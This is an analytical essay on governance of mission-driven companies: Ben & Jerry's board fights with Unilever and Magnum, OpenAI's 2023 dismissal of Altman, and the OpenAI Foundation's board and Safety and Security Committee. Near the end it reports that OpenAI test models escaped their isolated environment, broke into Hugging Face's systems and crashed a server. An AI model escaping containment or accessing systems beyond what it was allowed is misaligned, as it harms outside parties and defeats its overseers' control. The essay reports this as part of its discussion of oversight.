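The backlash fell mainly on Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

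The directors sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and the two sides later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever then refused to pay the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again and accused Unilever of censoring the company's statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

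### How the owner took back the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. As part of the change, Magnum limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

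Most of the lawsuit failed in August 2026, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). Judge Kevin Castel held that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over who sat on the board. They could still challenge the new rules on who was eligible to serve and sue in their own right over the missed payments.

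Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the company's charitable foundation. The directors Magnum chose had experience that included civil rights, free speech and environmental justice, according to Mirza (2026) in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. But Cohen argued that their appointment was improper and part of an attempt to undermine the mission's independence, according to Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

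The old foundation received about $5 million a year from Ben & Jerry's until 2025, when Unilever stopped the money and said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. The foundation will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins its legal challenge, according to Vermont Business Magazine (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum told Harvey that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026).

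The two sides also disagree about Mittal's conduct. Magnum alleges that she was abusive and fostered a toxic culture, as Claims Journal reported in *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

### Did the directors harm investors and the mission?

Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that they caused "double trouble". They harmed investors, which might have been a price worth paying for the mission, but they also achieved the opposite of what they believed the mission required. Fried and Reiter think this would probably not have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes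 in the paper.)

Unilever was clearly harmed, but nobody knows by how much. Fried and Reiter report that its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period, but note that it published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but in January 2022 Unilever also failed in an unpopular attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The pension funds' sales were small for a company worth about $150 billion. New York's fund, for instance, held $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1 per cent of the company.

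The argument that the directors harmed the mission is weaker. They failed to stop the sales, and Zinger ended up in a stronger position, but Fried and Reiter also argue that a boycott of Israel was never part of the company's historical mission. If they are right, losing the fight over the licence did little direct damage to the mission that Unilever had agreed to protect. The better criticism is that the directors put that mission at risk for a different cause.

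The directors also won a settlement that promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and at least $20 million for Palestinian farmers, although they say Unilever did not pay all it owed. Zinger would presumably have kept his licence even if there had been no board. A person who shared the directors' goals might think the fight had been worthwhile, at least until Magnum took over the board.

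Fried and Reiter present the case as one of directors who did too much, but the directors also had too little power. Although they could announce a boycott in the company's name, Unilever controlled the money, the staff and the chief executive, and found a way to keep the ice cream on sale. The directors might have succeeded if they had had full control, but they could not have started the fight if their role had been purely advisory. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power.

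The directors were also easier to remove than anyone had assumed. Fried and Reiter describe them as "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum removed them within weeks by rewriting the bylaws. They respond that the move was still being challenged in court, and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. Three months after their paper, Castel's ruling left the directors with a much narrower challenge. The power to choose their successors gives directors little protection if the owner can change who is eligible and the directors cannot sue on the company's behalf.

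### Two failures out of two

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's investors can vote to end its trust, so only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI count as fully insulated. Both had a public crisis. OpenAI's was the failed dismissal of its chief executive in 2023.

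Suppose a proportion p of such arrangements eventually break down. The chance that the first two both do is p². If p is 0.5, that chance is 25 per cent, so two failures are compatible with a design that works half the time. If p is 0.3, it is 9 per cent. It drops below 5 per cent, a common threshold in statistics, only when p is less than about 0.22. The two cases are therefore good evidence against the view that such boards almost never fail, but they can't show that most do.

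Even this calculation treats the companies as a random sample, which they are not. The outcomes may also depend as much on a few individuals, such as Mittal, as on the design. The Ben & Jerry's board worked for about 21 years before its first public crisis, but an AI company could face its most dangerous decisions in much less time.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well at some companies, even indefinitely. Their firmest prediction is that few companies will copy the fully insulated design. That prediction looks sound so far. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati adopted no such structure at the AI companies they founded after leaving senior posts at OpenAI.

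### Do foundation-owned companies count against the argument?

Novo Nordisk and Hershey seem to be counterexamples, since people with no personal stake have controlled both for decades without a collapse like Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter reply that these controllers want the same thing as investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school. One of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four purposes is to provide a stable basis for the company's business. The other three are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which need dividends.

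| Company | Who holds control | What the controlling body gains from profits | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | Dividends for research and grants | Yes |
| Hershey | A school's trust | Dividends for the school | Yes |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No dividends, which go mainly to a separate foundation | None, apart from the founder's descendants |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Unilever and the independent directors | Dividends for Unilever, none for the directors | Unilever's shareholders |

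In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value, the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chair and six other directors because it thought they had been too slow to respond to competition in the United States. An ordinary profit-seeking owner might have done the same. So the Danish record can't reassure investors about a board whose mission may require it to give up profit.

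The Danish evidence does, however, weaken part of Fried and Reiter's explanation, which stresses that guardians are unaccountable. The people who run Danish foundations don't answer to the other investors in their companies either, yet those companies do about as well as others. A lack of accountability is evidently not enough to cause a collapse. The directors must also want something that costs investors money.

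The severity of that conflict can change over time. Fried and Reiter describe the mission of Ben & Jerry's as sharply at odds with investors' interests from the beginning, but also write that nobody in 2000 would have imagined its directors fighting Unilever over Israel. The mission and the business were tolerably compatible for 20 years, and the conflict became serious only when later directors took up a cause that could cost Unilever far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

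The Novo Nordisk Foundation's humanitarian and social purposes are broad enough for its directors to take up an expensive cause too. But if that cause hurt the company, the foundation would have less to spend on everything else. The Ben & Jerry's directors could impose losses on Unilever without any comparable loss to their own budget. In this respect, the OpenAI Foundation is closer to the Novo Nordisk Foundation because it is a large shareholder, while Anthropic's trust is closer to the Ben & Jerry's board because it has no right to dividends.

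## What happened when OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and in 2019 it set up a business under the nonprofit's control. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors announced that they had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

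Many of the details come from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company and Altman. Former directors and executives testified at the trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so it did not decide whether the directors had been right.

### How nine directors became six

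In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk a five-person board made up of the two of them and the technology billionaires Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. OpenAI instead started with Altman and Musk as co-chairs of a self-perpetuating board.

The founders soon disagreed about control. In 2017 they considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority interest and appointed four of 12 directors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, would each have had one seat. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) noted in their live coverage of the trial that Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk or anyone else to have control. Musk left the board in February 2018.

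OpenAI (2019) listed eight directors in its announcement of the new business. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked there. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk. (TechCrunch named Sue Yoon at the time, not Zilis.)

In the announcement, OpenAI said that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the business at any one time. It also said that only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

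The voting rule amounted to automatic recusal, which goes further than the tests that charities and listed companies have to meet. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a conflict existed. It also did not say whether an indirect interest counted as a stake. For example, Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

By early 2023 the board had nine members. Karnofsky had left, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had joined. Three directors then left within months, and the board replaced none of them. Hoffman wanted to avoid conflicts with his other AI investments, and Hurd ran for president. Zilis, who has children with Musk, told a friend in February that she had to resign because Musk's own AI project had become well known. Altman had phoned her that day to tell her to go.

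These vacancies made the dismissal possible. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until the departures left a board majority that was not "obviously friendly" with Altman. The four directors who voted against Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but would have needed a fifth vote on a full board of nine.

### Six directors and their interests

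| Director | Position | Shares in OpenAI | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None, by his own account | Had an ownership interest in OpenAI's start-up fund; invested in Helion, a nuclear energy company |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Yes | Ran the company with Altman; invested in Helion |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Altman was his boss |
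| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None | Quora sells access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | Advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Toner did |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | None | Formerly at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work |

When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as independent and said the independent directors held no equity. The 2019 rule allowed a minority of the board to hold a financial interest, and two of the six directors did, although Fortune (2023) reported that none could. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

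Sutskever said at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). One of OpenAI's lawyers said at the same trial that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If the nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the company, Sutskever owned a little under 1 per cent. In November 2023 investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $860 million. The director who did most to build the case against Altman therefore probably had several hundred million dollars at risk.

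Altman had a personal interest in any vote on his own job, but he would pass an independence test that looked only at shares, because he had none in OpenAI. His investments could also create conflicts. Zilis testified that she was worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, which had no product yet. Altman and Brockman had Helion shares and might have gained from the deal even if OpenAI did not.

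Toner's ties were much looser. At Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI pointed out that Toner and Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. These connections matter mainly because the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger the day after they dismissed Altman.

### The case against Altman

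Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared that Altman would find a way to end their discussions if he learned of them. He sent them a similar memo about Brockman.

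The independent directors already had complaints of their own. Toner learned about ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being ... informed about things", the Daily Journal reported. Zilis, then a director, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, adds the complaints that Altman had misled the directors about safety procedures and about his interest in the start-up fund. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

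There were also personal quarrels. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it, but the following month he and Toner both voted to remove Altman. That weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Internal Tech Emails (2026) published the email from the court record in *The fate of civilization is at stake*.

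### Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it the next day. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned that day, and three senior researchers left too, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

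Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known about the dismissal beforehand and thought a director should have contacted him first, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023). Another investor told Fortune that the board had not informed investors either.

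On Saturday the directors heard a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. OpenAI had already said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

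OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The staff later quoted a version of this remark when criticising the board.

By Sunday evening Murati was working to bring Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Altman texted Murati to ask whether things looked good or bad, and she answered that they were "directionally very bad". Then Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

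Nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed a letter to the board, with Murati's name first, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The staff told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that all of them resign, appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. The staff also wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

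Many employees also had money at stake. Mathews (2023) reported that the planned sale of staff shares at an $86 billion valuation would probably fall through without Altman. A 0.01 per cent stake was worth $8.6 million at that valuation, up from $2.9 million in the previous sale. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman had returned as chief executive.

Sutskever signed the letter too. He wrote on Monday morning that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023). That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, the three directors without shares, still resisting.

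Money may not have changed Sutskever's mind. He said under oath that he had not been concerned about losing his equity, and he had owned the same shares when he wrote the memo. He also gave another reason for wanting to avoid a collapse. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but thought that these were "definitely" not such circumstances. Still, a share sale depended on the outcome, so the vote to reinstate Altman looks like the kind of conflict OpenAI described in 2019. If that rule still applied, Sutskever should not have voted on it, but Reuters reports that he did.

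The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November, under which Altman returned as chief executive. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board and promised an independent review of what had happened.

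### What the lawyers found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. They did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had the authority to dismiss him, but in WilmerHale's view his conduct did not require it.

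Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, so they had a stake in the result. OpenAI never published the full report, and Zilis complained at the trial that the public had not learned what really happened. But the summary partly supported the old directors as well as Altman. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith". The findings in the old directors' favour are more credible because their successors had little reason to publish them.

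The finding about safety is compatible with the complaint that Altman misled the board about safety procedures. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but they needed to trust the person who told them whether it was safe.

After the review, the board gave Altman back his seat and added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. The deal had kept Altman off the board for less than four months.

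### Haste and silence

Sutskever said that the board rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters". Nadella called the affair "amateur city". These criticisms are only partly fair, since D'Angelo had run Quora for years and McCauley had been an OpenAI director for five. The directors' worst failure was having no workable plan for the day after the dismissal.

Murati was essential to any such plan. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not tell her team that she had helped to prompt it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors could have found out before the vote whether Murati would defend the decision in public. If she would not, they needed another candidate.

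The directors had a good reason for secrecy before the vote. There were six of them, so losing one of the four votes against Altman would have produced a three-three tie and left him in place. But once he was out, silence only hurt them. Nadella said he could not get a clear explanation from them. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a report in an AI newsletter. Perhaps they were protecting Murati and Sutskever, their main sources, but by Monday both had signed the letter against them.

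These mistakes had little to do with the directors' lack of a financial stake. Sutskever was a large shareholder and handled the process no better than the others. Even a director without shares needs to know whether Microsoft, the company's main supplier of computing power, will support a decision, and she can find out without owning any. Directors with shares might have thought of Microsoft sooner, because its reaction would affect their own wealth.

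Toner's remark about destroying the company is more relevant. Fried and Reiter worry that directors who lose nothing if the company collapses will be too willing to risk a collapse. Still, a mission-driven board must be able to consider closing the company, or its promise to put the mission first has no force in an extreme case. The problem was that the directors hadn't persuaded anyone that this was such a case.

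### Evidence at second hand

The directors depended on Altman for information about the company, and they believed he was withholding it. So they turned to Sutskever, who relied heavily on Murati.

One example concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in November 2023. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting what the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about sending the model to an internal safety board. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and never asked Kwon. At his 2025 deposition, he did not know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other employees, but he could not recall anyone discussing whether to do so. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

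Murati later confirmed much of the second-hand evidence attributed to her, testifying that Altman undermined her and set executives against each other. But the board had not checked this evidence, so it could not use it to answer Shear or Nadella, especially when its main source was backing Altman.

Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors do worse when a company is hard for outsiders to learn about, which fits this case well. OpenAI's directors needed the power to question staff without going through Altman. Giving them shares would not have made the company easier to understand.

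### Was the dismissal a mistake?

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. He testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that it can't accept one who releases a model without a safety review and gives false assurances that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he had to assume that its version of the facts was true. Sutskever's ignorance about GPT-4 Turbo shows that some of those facts were uncertain.

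The evidence about Altman's honesty is stronger. DW reported that Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman was not trustworthy. Musk's lawyers chose these witnesses, but Murati had supported Altman's return and still testified that the problems continued afterwards. She said he told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions.

Yet Murati also described her concerns as "completely management related". Many companies tolerate a difficult chief executive who gets results, and WilmerHale thought Altman's conduct did not require the board to dismiss him. On the evidence now public, the directors had adequate grounds to dismiss him, but they had not investigated enough to be sure they should.

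Whichever view is right, the Thursday vote was a poor test of whether directors without a financial stake decide differently. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they cannot trust, and shareholders have as much reason as anyone to want truthful reports. The directors were not choosing between a safer product and a more profitable one. Sutskever, a shareholder, voted for the dismissal alongside three directors who owned no shares, so support for it did not follow financial interest.

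### Money the directors did not control

By Monday the directors had to either keep Altman out and lose almost all of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft, or give in and let him return. Other people's money mattered a great deal in that choice.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign credible by promising them new jobs, since people who resign in protest usually risk their income. The American Bazaar reported that Nadella testified he had feared the staff would leave en masse, which would be bad for both companies. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and she called this level of control "terrifying".

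The pending share sale gave staff a reason to want Altman back, but nobody can tell how much it affected them. They also complained about the process of his removal, and many had worked with him for years. Some must have signed the staff letter because everyone around them had. Murati, who also wanted him back, thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Even employees who owned no shares had good reason to sign if they wanted to keep the team together.

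OpenAI's management could also use staff shares as leverage. In 2024 it emerged that the company's exit documents included provisions for taking back shares that employees had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never used these provisions and that he was embarrassed by them. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by an exit agreement. His choice shows that some staff would give up their shares for a principle, but also that speaking freely could cost them their equity.

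Having no personal stake in the outcome did little to help the directors resist this pressure. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, he would have rebuilt the laboratory inside Microsoft, where they had no power, so even a director who cared only about the mission could have voted to bring him back.

The 2019 rule covered directors' own financial interests and, as far as anyone has shown, the three independent directors complied with it. No rule stopped staff and investors from leaving together. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

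## How independent is the OpenAI Foundation's board since the 2025 restructuring?

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company, now called OpenAI Group PBC, and has filled that company's board with its own directors.

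### Control with 26 per cent of the shares

The Foundation held 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent.

The Foundation can elect the company's board alone, which a holder of 26 per cent normally can't do, because it also holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint directors. It can also dismiss directors at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that somebody else can remove them too. But only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

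The Class N shares also carry vetoes. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its 26 per cent stake and still control the board.

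### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, eight of whom were in place by mid-2026. Two bank chiefs joined the boards of both the Foundation and the OpenAI company in July, as OpenAI considered listing its shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September.

| Foundation director | Background | Role at the company |
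|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI start-up | Director and chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director |
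| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank, a digital bank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Non-voting observer |

Larry Summers and Fidji Simo, who were directors in 2024, have left the board. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo remains.

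When all its directors are present, the Foundation's board needs six votes to make a decision. Kolter and Christiano would therefore need four votes from directors who also sit on the company's board. To have the Foundation replace the company's directors for neglecting safety, they would have to persuade some of those directors to vote to remove themselves or one another.

The overlap also weakens the Foundation's vetoes. If the company's directors agree to sell it, the Foundation must approve the sale, but nine of the 11 people voting on that approval will already have voted on the sale as company directors. Fama and Jensen's argument for boards depended on one group proposing decisions and another approving them.

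OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards to avoid "fragmented governance". This helps the Foundation's directors find out what is happening inside the business, which the directors who dismissed Altman struggled to do. A Foundation director who also sits on the company's board reads its papers and questions its managers. But Kolter and Christiano get much of the same access as observers, so the Foundation could keep its directors informed without giving nine of them a second set of duties.

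### What OpenAI promised

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained largely the same commitments as California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them concern who may sit where:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent. They can't be employees or managers, and the company's board must find that they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement.
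- Only independent directors may sit on the company's committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance.
- The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, must stay off the company's board but may observe all its meetings.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
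- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The independence test applies to the company's board, not the Foundation's. It is looser than Nasdaq's in one way, because it automatically disqualifies only employees and managers. For anyone else, the directors decide whether their colleague is independent. OpenAI can easily meet the independence requirement because Altman is the only executive on the board.

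The test could matter more if OpenAI lists its shares. Because the Foundation alone appoints the directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company on Nasdaq and be exempt from the exchange's rule that most directors be independent. The promise to California would still apply, but Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that the three independent committees exist.

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests. Under a separate commitment, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, which goes well beyond what Delaware law requires.

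The rule excludes one reason for haste but doesn't require caution, because a director could sincerely believe that an early release serves the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It is also hard to tell when the rule applies, because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. Setting a subscription price presumably doesn't count, and releasing a model that can break into computer systems presumably does, but a decision to train the next model faster might or might not.

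### Christiano and the deadline

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

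Christiano remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The recusal protects the government's work from a conflict of interest but does not limit his role at the Foundation.

Both agreements required the Foundation to appoint a second director who did not sit on the company's board by 28 October 2026. Christiano joined seven weeks before that deadline. Neither state required the new director to know anything about AI safety or to join the SSC, so in those respects OpenAI did more than it had to.

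The two states worded the condition differently. Delaware required "at least two directors", including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, Christiano's appointment doesn't count, and OpenAI should have moved an existing director, such as Seligman or Desmond-Hellmann, off the company's board. OpenAI had also written that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Even so, critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied the condition. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement but suggests that the timing of the appointment had more to do with publicity after a security incident that summer.

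Adding a newcomer left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sitting on the company's board, whereas moving a sitting director off the company's board would have reduced the overlap to eight of ten.

A company that wanted only approval from its board would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In posts translated by Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, he said there was a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future, and that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if the company acted well. He has one of 11 votes on the full board, so his influence will depend mostly on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

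### Who decides on a release?

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group normally assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the SSC can intervene.

The SSC dates from May 2024. Kolter chairs it, and its other members include Christiano and, according to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo and Nakasone, who both sit on the company's board. Under the agreements, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also promised California a contract, which it has not published, that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

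Altman makes the routine release decisions, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule him, so the people who would suffer commercially from a delay do not make the final decision. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the committee has decision control, which a board is supposed to have.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders can't tell how much independence these requests required without knowing which models were involved and how long the delays lasted. Management would have little reason to resist a week's delay to a minor model, so a six-month delay to the main product while a competitor released its own would be a much better test.

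Halting a release does not address dangers that arise before it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the attack. OpenAI says the committee will oversee the investigation.

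Staff apparently made these decisions, rather than directors. The rule that directors may consider only the mission has little effect on decisions that never reach them. The Safety and Security Committee could require staff to report such incidents, since its remit covers development, but there is no public evidence that it has its own employees to follow them up.

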